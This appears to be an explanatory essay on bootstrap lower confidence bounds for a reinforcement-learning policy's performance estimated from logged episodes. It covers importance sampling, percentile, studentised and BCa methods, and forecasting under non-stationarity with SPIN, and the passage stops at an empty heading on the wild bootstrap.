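# Bootstrap lower confidence bounds on a policy's future performance, and the search for policies that maximise them

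## What problem does a lower bound on a policy's performance solve?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to make good sequences of decisions by learning from the results of earlier ones. Its central object is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In many applications, a policy is already running, and its operators have a log of what it did and what followed. An algorithm can use that log to propose a policy that looks better, but the operators must then decide whether to switch to a policy that has never run.

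A lower confidence bound helps with that decision. It is a number, computed from the log, that lies below the new policy's true average result with a stated probability, say 95%. If the bound is higher than the current policy's average result, switching is a reasonable risk. Bootstrap methods compute the bound by resampling the log, and an optimiser can then search for the policy with the highest bound.

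### The parts of the problem

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from online advertising, using a simulator built from the web traffic of a Fortune 50 company. The state is a set of 31 numbers that summarise everything the system knows about a visitor. The action is the system's choice between two classes of advertisement. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The state then changes and the system chooses again, until 20 rounds complete an episode.

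The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, here the number of clicks. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, with γ between 0 and 1; in the advertising case γ = 1. The performance ρ(π) of a policy π is its expected return, which is the average return over infinitely many episodes. The return from a single episode is a poor estimate of that average. When the system picks advertisements at random, only about 0.38% of steps produce a click, so more than nine in ten episodes contain no clicks.

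Running a new policy is the direct way to measure its performance, but a bad policy can lose money in advertising and harm patients in medicine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives the example of a disease that is sometimes terminal. Doctors already follow a treatment policy, and their past cases are the log. Nobody would try an algorithm's proposed policy on patients just to see how well it works. Thomas also notes that reinforcement learning algorithms have a reputation for needing expert tuning and some luck, which gives operators little reason to trust their output without evidence.

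Performance therefore has to be estimated from logged episodes. Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's performance from episodes that other policies generated. The policy that generated a logged episode is called its behaviour policy.

### Reweighting the log

The episodes in a log depend on the policy that produced them. If the old policy rarely showed the second class of advertisement, the log contains few of the episodes that would be common under a new policy that shows it often. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

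Write β for the behaviour policy, π for the new one, τ for everything that happened in an episode and G(τ) for its return. Multiply each return by the ratio of the two probabilities, and take the average over the episodes that β generates:

Σ Pr(τ | β) × (Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)) × G(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) × G(τ) = ρ(π)

The sums run over all possible episodes. At first sight this is no use, because nobody knows Pr(τ | π), which depends on how visitors behave. But the probability of an episode is a product of factors, some from the environment and some from the policy, and the environment's factors are the same above and below the line. They cancel. What remains is a product over the steps of the episode:

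w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. An operator who recorded the old policy's action probabilities can compute w(τ) exactly, without a model of the visitors. The importance-weighted return is w(τ)G(τ), and its average over the logged episodes estimates ρ(π). This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated logs it averages out to the true performance.

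The derivation divides by Pr(τ | β), which makes sense only if the old policy could have produced every episode that the new one might. A behaviour policy that gives every action some probability in every state guarantees this, and *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) assumes such a policy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) If the condition fails and returns cannot be negative, the missing episodes drop out of the sum. Thomas proves that the estimate is then never too high on average, so any bias is in the safe direction for a lower bound.

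Weighted importance sampling, a popular variant, lacks this protection. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of possible returns and usually reduces its variance a great deal. It also introduces some bias, which fades as data accumulate provided the condition holds. Suppose the condition fails because the old policy always took an action with reward 1, while the new policy takes that action half the time and otherwise takes one with reward 0. The new policy's performance is 0.5, but the weighted estimate is 1 no matter how many episodes are logged.

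There is also some waste in the ordinary formula. A click at step 3 cannot depend on the advertisement shown at step 15, yet the formula multiplies that click by the ratio from step 15 anyway. The per-decision form, which Thomas credits to Precup (2000), weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step:

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ wₜ, where wₜ is the product of the ratios from step 1 to step t

Dropping the later ratios leaves the average unchanged, because each averages to 1. In any state s, the old policy takes action a with probability β(a | s), so summing over all actions gives an expected ratio of Σ β(a | s) × π(a | s) / β(a | s) = Σ π(a | s) = 1. This also requires the old policy to give some probability to every action the new one might take. Chandak and colleagues build their method on the per-decision form.

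### Why long episodes make the estimates noisy

The weights can vary widely even though their average is 1. Suppose the old policy chose between the two classes of advertisement by a fair coin at each step of a 20-step episode, and the new policy ignores the visitor's features and shows the first class with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.6, the variance of the weight is about 1.2, which is manageable. At 0.9, it is about 20,000. At 1, the weight is zero unless the old policy chose the first class at all 20 steps, in which case it is 2²⁰, a little over a million. A log of 10,000 episodes has less than a 1% chance of containing such an episode, and without one the estimate is exactly zero, however good the new policy is. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare logs that do contain one give estimates far too high, and the errors cancel on average.

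The spread grows exponentially with the length of the episode, because each step at which the two policies differ multiplies the weight by another uncertain factor. Thomas measured the effect on a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid for up to 100 steps. He logged 500,000 episodes of random moves and used them to evaluate a much better policy, whose true performance was 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted returns also averaged 0.900, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68.261. The largest value that the policies' action probabilities allowed was 8.889 × 10⁵⁹. An estimate from a few dozen of those episodes would most likely have been too low, and occasionally far too high.

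On the same episodes, the per-decision values ranged only from about 0.800 to 1.601. This overstates the advantage of the per-decision form, because part of each value is a constant that the formula leaves unweighted. Thomas's bounds on the raw return were −1,000 and 109, so rescaling returns to the 0–1 range adds a constant of about 0.90. When he shifted the rewards so that none was negative, and the weights therefore applied to the constant too, the largest value rose to 60.494 and the mean squared error was 72% of that of ordinary weighting. The per-decision form helps far more when rewards arrive steadily through a long episode. For one such pair of policies, ordinary weighting had on average 15 times the mean squared error of the shifted per-decision form. The per-decision form makes no difference when the only reward comes at the last step.

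Reweighting cannot make up for episodes that are missing from the log. In another of Thomas's gridworld tests, a single sequence of moves made up about half of the new policy's episodes but had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the old policy. After four million logged episodes, the per-decision and weighted estimates of the new policy's performance were still nearer to the old policy's 0.90 than to the true value of 0.97.

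In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill report estimators whose mean squared errors are often orders of magnitude below those of earlier methods. But an operator with a single estimate from one log still can't tell from that estimate how far off it might be.

### Ten episodes and a coin

A small example shows the difficulty without any long products. Suppose there are ten episodes of one step each. A fair coin chose between actions A and B in each episode, and each action was chosen five times.

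| Action | Rewards in the log | Weight under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | θ / 0.5 = 2θ |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | (1 − θ) / 0.5 = 2(1 − θ) |

The new policy picks A with probability θ. The rewards for A add up to 3 and those for B to 2, so the estimated performance is

(3 × 2θ + 2 × 2(1 − θ)) / 10 = 0.4 + 0.2θ

The estimate rises linearly from 0.4 at θ = 0 to 0.6 at θ = 1. Anyone relying on the estimate alone would always pick A and expect 0.6, compared with the 0.5 obtained using the coin.

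The evidence for that choice is one extra success in five tries. If A and B were equally good, each returning 1 with probability 0.5, A would still come out ahead in about 38% of logs with five tries of each. Because the estimate is a straight line in θ, it is highest at one end or the other unless the two actions tie exactly, so a search for the highest estimate ends at a policy that always takes the same action, however small the difference between the two. The estimate is also least reliable at the ends. At θ = 1 the five B episodes have weight zero and the A episodes count double, giving weighted returns of 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and five zeros. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value, is about 0.31 at θ = 1 and 0.17 at θ = 0.5, while the estimated gain from moving from θ = 0.5 to θ = 1 is only 0.1.

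### The safety requirement

What the operators want can be put in one line. Let D be the log, alg(D) the policy that the algorithm returns after reading it, ρ₀ the performance of the baseline (normally the policy already in use), and α the allowed failure rate. The requirement is

Pr( ρ(alg(D)) < ρ₀ ) ≤ α

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) states the requirement this way, with δ in place of α, and leaves both ρ₀ and α to the user. The probability is over the logs that could have been collected, so if logging and learning were repeated from scratch many times, at most a fraction α of the attempts should end with a policy worse than the baseline. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which leaves the baseline in place and does not count as a failure. An algorithm that always returned this would be safe but useless, so the practical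 aim is to find improvements often while still meeting the requirement.

Picking the policy with the highest point estimate doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose A is very slightly worse than B, and the coin is the baseline. In nearly 38% of logs with five tries each of A and B, this method would choose the policy that always picks A, which is worse than the coin, even though the user may have set α at 5%.

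A lower bound can limit the risk of deploying a policy worse than the baseline, at least when the policy is chosen in advance. Suppose L is computed from the log and satisfies L ≤ ρ(π) with probability at least 1 − α, where ρ(π) is the policy's true performance, and we deploy π only if L is at least the baseline's performance, ρ₀. A policy worse than the baseline can pass this test only if L exceeds ρ(π), which happens with probability at most α. This argument does not hold if a search used the same log to choose π, so these algorithms keep some data aside for the test.

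Both 2015 papers assume that the environment stays the same from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues drop this assumption and require that the new policy do at least as well as the existing policy in a particular future episode, with probability at least 1 − α. Because the environment may change, the existing policy's performance in that episode is also unknown.

Importance sampling was in use for reinforcement learning by 2000, in Precup's work, but it gave estimates with no margin of error. Thomas found two earlier attempts at practical margins, by Mannor and colleagues in 2007 and Bottou and colleagues in 2013. The long tail of the weighted returns made useful bounds hard to obtain. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* illustrates this with 100,000 episodes of a simplified mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth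 to get out of a valley. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10⁹·⁴. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, a textbook bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

Thomas and colleagues got a lower bound of 0.154 from the same episodes. They capped the weighted returns at a threshold before applying a sharper inequality. Capping can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the uncapped average. Their guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it requires more data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the amount needed for a tight bound as prohibitive in fields such as robotics, where episodes are scarce, and uses approximate bounds from the bootstrap instead.

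## How does resampling logged returns give a lower bound?

An operator could judge how far off an estimate from one log might be by collecting many more logs of the same size in the same way and seeing how much the estimate varies between them. In practice the operator has only the one log, so the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, makes substitutes by drawing episodes from it at random.

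"Bootstrap" has two other meanings in reinforcement learning, neither of which involves resampling. Many algorithms learn a value for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. They move each estimate towards the reward just received plus their own estimate for the next state, and researchers call this bootstrapping because one estimate helps to produce another. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the word for a different method. Wherever the log holds too few examples of an action in a state, the paper's algorithm (SPIBB) copies the baseline policy's probability for that action and optimises only the rest. From here on, "bootstrap" means Efron's method.

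### Treating the log as the whole population

The importance-weighted returns of the n logged episodes, X₁, …, Xₙ, have average X̄, which estimates the true performance ρ(π). A bound requires an estimate of how the error X̄ − ρ(π) varies from log to log. This variation cannot be observed directly, because ρ(π) is unknown and there is only one X̄.

We can treat the n logged episodes as the entire population, whose true average is then X̄, which we know. We can repeatedly draw a new log of n episodes from this population, compute its average ξ, and see how far ξ falls from X̄. In *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, Carpenter and Bithell (2000) explain that the bootstrap principle is to use the relationship between ξ and X̄ as a guide to the relationship between X̄ and the unknown true average.

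For a lower bound on a policy's performance, the simplest version goes like this:

1. Compute the importance-weighted return of every logged episode under the new policy.
2. Draw n of these numbers at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the n numbers to get one resampled mean ξ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B resampled means.
5. Sort them and take the one in position α(B + 1). With α = 0.05 and B = 1,999, that is the 100th smallest.

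The bootstrap resamples whole episodes, never single steps, because each step in an episode depends on the steps before it, while separate episodes are independent. This follows Carpenter and Bithell's general rule that the simulation should mirror the process that produced the data. By the same rule, a drifting environment needs a different scheme, the wild bootstrap, because drawing episodes in random order discards the drift.

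A resample omits any given episode with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% unless n is tiny. So if one episode with an enormous weight supplies most of the estimate, more than a third of the resampled means will exclude it, and the low percentile will be close to the estimate from the remaining episodes. A cautious bound should behave this way. But the bootstrap can only draw recorded episodes, so it can't account for large weights that are missing from the log.

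### The ten episodes again

In the earlier ten-episode example, action A succeeded three times in five and B twice, and the new policy picks A with probability θ.

At θ = 0.5 the new policy is identical to the one that produced the log, so every weight is 1 and the weighted returns are five ones and five zeros. Each draw is a one with probability 0.5, so the resampled mean is a Binomial(10, 0.5) count divided by 10. At θ = 1 the weighted returns are three twos and seven zeros, so the resampled mean is a Binomial(10, 0.3) count multiplied by 0.2. With ten episodes, we can write down both distributions exactly and don't need to simulate them.

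| Value | Chance that the resampled mean is at or below it, θ = 0.5 | The same, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% | 38.3% |

The 5th percentile is the smallest value at which the chance reaches 5%, which is 0.2 in both columns. Moving from the coin to "always A" raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 but doesn't change the bound, because the standard error nearly doubles. Both bounds are well below 0.5, so an operator who wanted 95% confidence of beating the coin would keep the coin.

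The exact tie is a coincidence that arises because there are so few possible values. At 90% confidence, the bounds are 0.3 for the coin and 0.2 for always choosing A. At 97.5%, they are 0.2 and 0.

Simulation would add a little noise. At θ = 0.5, the chance of a resampled mean of 0.2 or less is 5.5%, so close to 5% that about one run in six with B = 1,999 would give 0.3 instead of 0.2. Carpenter and Bithell call this Monte Carlo error and distinguish it from bootstrap error, which comes from using the sample in place of the population. More resamples can make the Monte Carlo error as small as desired, but only more episodes can reduce the bootstrap error. For 90–95% intervals, Carpenter and Bithell report that most practitioners suggest a B between 1,000 and 2,000.

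### Percentile bounds

Step 5 above is the percentile method. If ξ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest resampled mean, the bound is

L = ξ₍α(B+1)₎

According to Carpenter and Bithell, this is exactly right if, after some increasing transformation such as a logarithm, the estimate's error is normally distributed around zero with a spread that does not depend on the true value. Nobody needs to find the transformation, because an increasing function preserves the sorted order. The method also never gives an impossible value, so the bound can't be negative if none of the returns are.

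The low percentile measures how far an estimate can undershoot the truth. This is odd because a lower bound fails when X̄ lands far above the truth, so the possible overshoot seems the more relevant distance. Carpenter and Bithell quote the statistician Peter Hall's description of using the percentile this way as "looking up the wrong statistical tables backwards". The two distances are equal when errors are symmetric, but they differ here because weighted returns have a long upper tail.

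The obvious repair, subtracting the overshoot ξ₍(1−α)(B+1)₎ − X̄ from X̄, gives a bound further from the correct one than the percentile method does when X̄ is the average of data with a long upper tail. This happens because the spread varies from log to log. A log that happens to contain several huge weighted returns has both a high average and a large measured spread, so the repair subtracts too much when the estimate is too high.

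### Studentised bounds

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, deals with this by measuring errors in units of the standard error. Let s be the standard error of X̄, which is the standard deviation of the Xᵢ divided by √n, and let s* be the same quantity for a resample. For each resample compute

T* = (ξ − X̄) / s*

and let t* be the value that 95% of the T* fall below (in general, 1 − α of them). The bound is

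L = X̄ − s × t*

If we took t* from a table of Student's t distribution instead, we would get the ordinary one-sided t bound, which assumes that X̄ is normally distributed. For ten observations, the table gives t* = 1.83. In the ten-episode example at θ = 1, the resamples give t* = 1.2, because resamples with many successes have both a high mean and a large s*, so T* is rarely large. The studentised bound is therefore 0.6 − 0.306 × 1.2 = 0.23, compared with 0.04 for the t bound.

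For an average, a one-line formula gives each s*. More complicated statistics need a second bootstrap inside each resample, for which Carpenter and Bithell suggest about 25 further resamples. They also warn that the method performs very poorly if the standard error depends strongly on the estimate, and suggest plotting one against the other to check. With importance-weighted returns, the plot should show a dependence, for the reason just given. The bound can also fall outside the possible range, so a policy whose returns are never negative may get a negative lower bound.

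### The BCa bound, step by step

Thomas and colleagues used the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Like the percentile method, BCa returns one of the sorted resampled means or a point between two neighbours, but it chooses the position differently. It relaxes the condition behind the percentile method, using a bias correction to allow the transformed estimate to be off-centre and an acceleration correction to allow its spread to change with the true value.

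The algorithm starts by drawing B = 2,000 resamples, averaging each and sorting the averages. It then computes the bias term

z₀ = Φ⁻¹( share of resampled means below X̄ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If exactly half the resampled means are below X̄, then z₀ = 0. With a long upper tail slightly more than half are below, and z₀ is positive.

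Next comes the acceleration, which describes how fast the spread changes as the true value changes. The algorithm estimates it with the jackknife, an older technique that leaves out one observation at a time. Let yᵢ be the average of all the weighted returns except the i-th, and ȳ the average of the yᵢ. Then, with a now standing for the acceleration and not an action,

a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / ( 6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2) )

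For an average, this reduces to the sample's skewness divided by 6√n. Skewness, the standard measure of lopsidedness, is zero for symmetric data and positive when the upper tail is longer.

The algorithm combines the two terms into an adjusted position in the sorted list. With z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is 1.645 for a 95% bound,

z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀))

Q = (B + 1) Φ(z_L)

If both corrections are zero, z_L = −1.645 and Q = 100, which gives the percentile bound. With 20 observations and a skewness of 1.4, z₀ and a are both about 0.053, z_L is −1.42, and Q is about 157. The correction therefore raises the bound from the 100th smallest resampled mean to roughly the 157th.

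Q is seldom a whole number, so the last step interpolates between the two neighbouring resampled means. The formula in Carpenter and Bithell, the source that the 2015 paper cites, starts from the lower neighbour and adds a fraction of the gap. The formula printed in the 2015 paper starts from X̄ instead, which would put the "lower bound" near the estimate itself and make it too high about half the time. Thomas and colleagues report error rates of around 5%, so their experiments can't have used the printed formula. Anyone implementing the method should use Carpenter and Bithell's version.

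The acceleration a never exceeds 1/6, because the skewness of n observations cannot exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1). This limits how much the correction can adjust for a skewed sample.

On the ten episodes the methods disagree a good deal:

| 95% lower bound | θ = 0.5 (estimate 0.5) | θ = 1 (estimate 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Percentile | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Studentised | 0.125 | 0.23 |
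| BCa | 0.2 | 0 |

The BCa entry is 0 because the algorithm counts only the resampled means strictly below X̄, and about a quarter of them equal X̄ exactly. This makes z₀ negative when it should be near zero. Counting half of the ties changes the entry to 0.2. Ties become rare once the weights take many different values, but a log of short episodes that mostly end with no click could produce many of them. I would not read the rest of the table as a ranking, because ten episodes are too few for any of these methods to give stable results, and the choice of method matters more here than the difference between the policies.

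### How fast the errors shrink

Carpenter and Bithell tested several constructions on 10,000 samples of 20 observations from an exponential distribution with a true mean of 1. They built two-sided 99% intervals, so the lower end should have exceeded the true mean about 50 times. It did so once with the percentile method, 48 times with the studentised method, 50 times with BCa, and never with the "obvious repair" of subtracting the overshoot. BCa with the bias term but no acceleration produced 5 such cases, so nearly all of the improvement in this case came from the acceleration.

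These figures make the two better methods look more accurate than they would be on logged returns. Carpenter and Bithell note that the studentised method has no theoretical error in this example, but this holds only if the artificial samples are drawn from a fitted exponential curve rather than from the 20 observations. An operator with a log of weighted returns has no such curve to draw from.

Large-sample theory explains the pattern. For a one-sided bound on an average, the gap between the actual and intended error rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with the t bound and the percentile method, and to 1/n with the studentised and BCa methods. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many episodes with the t bound, but only twice as many with the BCa bound.

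The slower rate comes from skewness. Write κ for the skewness of the weighted returns and φ for the standard normal density. To a first approximation, the chance that the t bound is too high is

α − κ (2z² + 1) φ(z) / (6√n)

which for α = 0.05 is 0.05 − 0.11κ/√n. For the percentile method the 0.11 becomes 0.081, so that method removes about a quarter of the skewness error. The studentised and BCa corrections remove this term entirely and leave only smaller ones.

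The sign of κ determines whether the t bound is too high more or less often than the user allowed. With a long upper tail, κ is positive and the bound is too high less often, which is safe but makes the bound lower than necessary. If returns can be negative, for instance because the rewards are costs, a rare episode with a large weight can pull the average down. The long tail is then on the lower side, κ is negative, and the bound is too high more often than allowed. Thomas and colleagues rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the t bound tends to err on the safe side in their experiments, but a t-test on raw negative returns does not have this protection.

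According to Carpenter and Bithell, the theory also requires that the estimate be a smooth function of sample averages and that its standardised error approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. An average of weighted returns meets both conditions when the weights have an upper limit. But the theory does not establish how large n must be, and for weighted returns it may have to be very large.

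### The gamma simulation

Thomas and colleagues checked the methods by simulation before using them on policies. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed 95% lower bounds on the mean in 100,000 trials per size and counted how often the bound was above 100.

The BCa bound was too high in about 5% of trials at every sample size. The t bound was too high less often in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bound from the concentration inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, was never too high. The approximation above fits the t bound's behaviour. The distribution's skewness is √2, which gives an error rate of about 3.9% at 200 samples and 4.7% at 2,000.

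Thomas repeated the exercise in his dissertation with a million trials and samples as small as 5. There, the BCa bound's error rate is above 5%, although close to it over most of the range. He concludes that the t-test and BCa are best thought of as having an error rate of roughly α, rather than one kept below α. The excess is small in the plot, but it means that a user who has promised somebody a 5% limit can't rely on BCa to guarantee it.

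This one distribution confirms the direction of the t-test's error when the upper tail is long. It also shows that the BCa corrections work when the skewness is moderate and a sample of 20 already contains signs of it, and that a bound which assumes nothing about shape can be extremely cautious. It doesn't show how loose the cautious bounds are, because counting errors doesn't measure how far below 100 they fell, and a method that always gave zero as its lower bound would also have made no errors.

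A test on gamma-distributed data cannot establish that BCa is reliable for importance-weighted returns. Thomas and colleagues describe the gamma distribution's upper tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, which may be fair for policies that barely differ from the behaviour policy but is not fair in general. In the gridworld test described earlier, the largest of 500,000 weighted returns was about 76 times the average. A single draw from this gamma distribution has less than a one in 10⁶³ chance of exceeding 76 times the distribution's mean.

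For the coin example with 20 steps, the table below shows the skewness of the weights alone, as if every episode had the same return. It also shows how many episodes are needed for the skewness term in the t-test's error to fall to one percentage point.

| Distribution | Skewness | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 2 | 1.4 | 240 |
| Weights, new policy picks the first class with probability 0.6 | 3.9 | 1,850 |
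| Weights, new policy picks it with probability 0.9 | 730 | 64 million |

In the last row, the BCa corrections would not fix the bound for a log of ordinary size. They rely on the sample skewness, which cannot exceed about 32 in a log of 1,000 episodes, however large the true skewness is. The gamma simulation does not test this case, because its samples resemble the distribution they came from.

Thomas and colleagues also argue for BCa on the grounds that medical researchers commonly use it to analyse results where mistakes have serious consequences. I don't think this carries much weight. Blood pressures and survival times are not usually multiplied by a product of 20 probability ratios, as the logged returns are here, so BCa's good record in medicine comes from much less extreme data.

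BCa does worse in broader simulations than in the gamma plot. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, tested one-sided bounds on seven distributions, several statistics and sample sizes from 4 to 256, with 10,000 repetitions of each combination. With results pooled across distributions and statistics, BCa did poorly in small samples. From 64 observations on, it had the second-best average accuracy, after the double bootstrap, which resamples each resample to work out which percentile to read. Even at 256 observations, BCa missed their strictest standard in 59% of settings. That standard requires a nominal 95% bound to hold in roughly 94.5% to 95.5% of samples. None of their distributions has a tail like the one in the last row of the table above, although the log-normal is much more skewed than the gamma.

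For averages, their review of earlier studies finds that the usual recommendation of BCa rests mostly on theory and that the studentised bootstrap does better in practice. Their own results are mixed. Bounds on a mean missed the strict standard in 64% of settings with the studentised method, 60% with BCa and 76% with the percentile method, but the studentised bounds missed by less on their measure of average error. Since policy performance is an average and its standard error takes almost no computation, the studentised bootstrap seems at least as natural a choice as BCa. Five years later, Chandak and colleagues chose a studentised bound for forecasts of future performance, while acknowledging that bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage with a finite number of samples.

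## How can past episodes bound performance in a future that differs from the past?

The bounds described so far ignore the order of the episodes. That is harmless if every episode comes from the same environment, but not if visitors' tastes or a patient's response to insulin change over time. Suppose that five successive episodes give estimates of 0.50, 0.62, 0.58, 0.74 and 0.76 for a policy's performance. The average is 0.64, and Student's t gives a 95% lower bound of 0.54. Reversing the order changes neither number, but a straight line fitted to the estimates predicts 0.832 for the sixth episode in the original order and 0.448 in the reverse order. In the reverse order, the lower bound is well above the forecast. An operator whose baseline performs at 0.50 would therefore switch to a policy that will do worse than the baseline if the trend continues.

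A longer log doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the past average. Dropping old episodes helps a little. In the reverse order, the last two episodes average 0.56, which is closer to 0.448 but still too high. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* that this lag affects every method that gives past episodes only positive weights. If one policy did worse than another in every past episode but was improving fast, its weighted average would still be lower, even if it was about to overtake the other.

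### Why some assumption about the drift is unavoidable

If the environment can change in any way, past episodes carry no information about the next one. In the advertising example, an episode produces between 0 and 20 clicks. If tomorrow's visitors may behave in any way, no lower bound above 0 on tomorrow's performance is valid, however many episodes the operator has logged.

The usual remedy is to limit how much the environment can change from one episode to the next, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Chandak and colleagues worked out what this would give before designing their algorithm, SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings). Suppose that between consecutive episodes the expected reward for any action in any state changes by at most ε_R. Suppose also that the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most ε_P in total, adding up the absolute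 changes. If rewards lie between −R and R, then any policy's performance changes over δ episodes by at most Cδ, where

C = γR ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

(Here δ is a number of episodes, not the failure rate that Thomas and colleagues write as δ.)

The proof adds up the changes between consecutive episodes and splits each into two parts, one from changes in the rewards in the states the policy visits and one from changes in which states it visits. A changed reward matters at every step, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ). A changed transition can also divert the policy for the rest of the episode, which gives another such factor.

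The squared factor makes the limit very loose when γ is close to 1. The table uses R = 1 and ε_P = ε_R = 0.001, which would describe an extremely stable environment.

| γ | Possible returns | Largest change per episode | Episodes until the limit spans the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 to 10 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 0.99 | −100 to 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.999 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

Some of the growth in the third column comes from the wider range of returns. As a percentage of that range, the limit rises from 0.5% to 50% per episode. Values of γ near 0.999 are realistic. In the diabetes simulation that Chandak and colleagues use, an episode is one day with 1,440 one-minute steps, so with a much smaller γ, rewards from most of the day would barely count.

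A sharper proof would not tighten the limit much. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the limit holds with equality, but it sets γ = 0, which removes the squared term. Another example keeps that term and comes close to the limit. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step in a good state and −1 per step in a bad state that it can never leave. In one episode it always stays in the good state. In the next, it has a 0.0005 chance per step of falling into the bad one, so ε_P = 0.001. With γ = 0.99, performance drops by 9.4, from 100 to 90.6, and the theorem allows a drop of 9.9. Tiny changes in the dynamics can therefore have large effects, so limiting those changes is too weak an assumption for a useful bound.

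### Treating performance as a time series

SPIN instead makes an assumption about performance directly. Let Mᵢ be the environment in episode i, k the number of episodes so far, and f(i) a fixed list of d numbers computed from the episode number, called time features. For every policy π there must be coefficients b such that

ρ(π, Mᵢ) = f(i)·b + uᵢ, for i = 1, …, k + δ

where the uᵢ are independent random terms with mean zero. Taking f(i) = (1) gives a flat trend and recovers the stationary case. Taking f(i) = (1, i) gives a straight line. Chandak and colleagues mostly use Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of different frequencies and can add up to a wide variety of smooth curves.

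The conditions on the noise are fairly mild, since its distribution can be unknown and can differ from episode to episode. The conditions on the trend are more demanding. The same features must describe every policy's trend, both in the log and up to the future episode, though their coefficients can differ between policies. Because the number of features stays fixed as the log grows, the trend must also have some global pattern, such as a repeating cycle.

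One NeurIPS reviewer of Chandak and colleagues' paper asked what the assumption implies about changes in rewards and dynamics, another noted that the features seem to be known in advance, and a third found it unclear how many real problems would qualify. In a blog post about the paper, Chandak and colleagues list the first question as open. They suggest goodness-of-fit tests to warn users when the assumption fails. Such tests can reveal a poor fit to past episodes, but a curve that fits those episodes well can still predict future performance badly.

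Given the assumption, the forecast takes three steps, which SPIN inherits from Prognosticator, the algorithm in *Optimizing for the Future*:

1. For each past episode i, compute the per-decision importance-weighted estimate Yᵢ of how the new policy would have performed in that episode.
2. Fit the features to these estimates by least squares. With F the matrix whose rows are f(1), …, f(k), the fitted coefficients are b̂ = (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀY.
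3. Extrapolate to the future episode: ρ̂ = f(k + δ)·b̂.

None of this needs a model of the environment, however complicated the environment is, because the method tracks a single number per episode. If a policy will run for several episodes before the next update, SPIN forecasts its average performance over those episodes.

The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates, and the weights depend only on the features and the episode numbers. For a straight line fitted to five episodes, the weights for the sixth are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 1, so a flat series gives a flat forecast. The negative weights allow the forecast to follow a trend, because a lower estimate in episode 1 makes the line steeper and raises the forecast for episode 6.

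Following the trend makes the forecast noisier. If every estimate is equally noisy, the variance of this forecast is 5.5 times that of the average of the five. For a long log, the ratio for the next episode is about 4, so a straight-line forecast needs about four times as many episodes as an average to reach the same precision. The ratio rises to about 28 for a forecast as far ahead as the log is long. However, Chandak and colleagues prove in the Prognosticator paper that even in a stationary environment, where there is no drift, the forecast is unbiased and converges to the true performance, as long as the estimates are independent and the features include a constant.

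A less noisy version fits the curve to the observed returns and counts each episode in proportion to its importance weight. An episode that the new policy would almost never produce then has almost no influence, instead of entering the regression as an estimate near zero. This is the time-series form of weighted importance sampling, and it has the same small bias. SPIN uses the ordinary version.

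The Fourier features in both 2020 papers are sin(2πni) and cos(2πni) for whole numbers n. If i is a whole episode number, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1, so all episodes get identical features and the regression has no unique solution. Dividing i by a period P solves this, but P should be longer than the log unless the operator knows the length of the cycle, because with P = k the forecast for episode k + 1 equals the fitted value for episode 1.

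### The wild bootstrap

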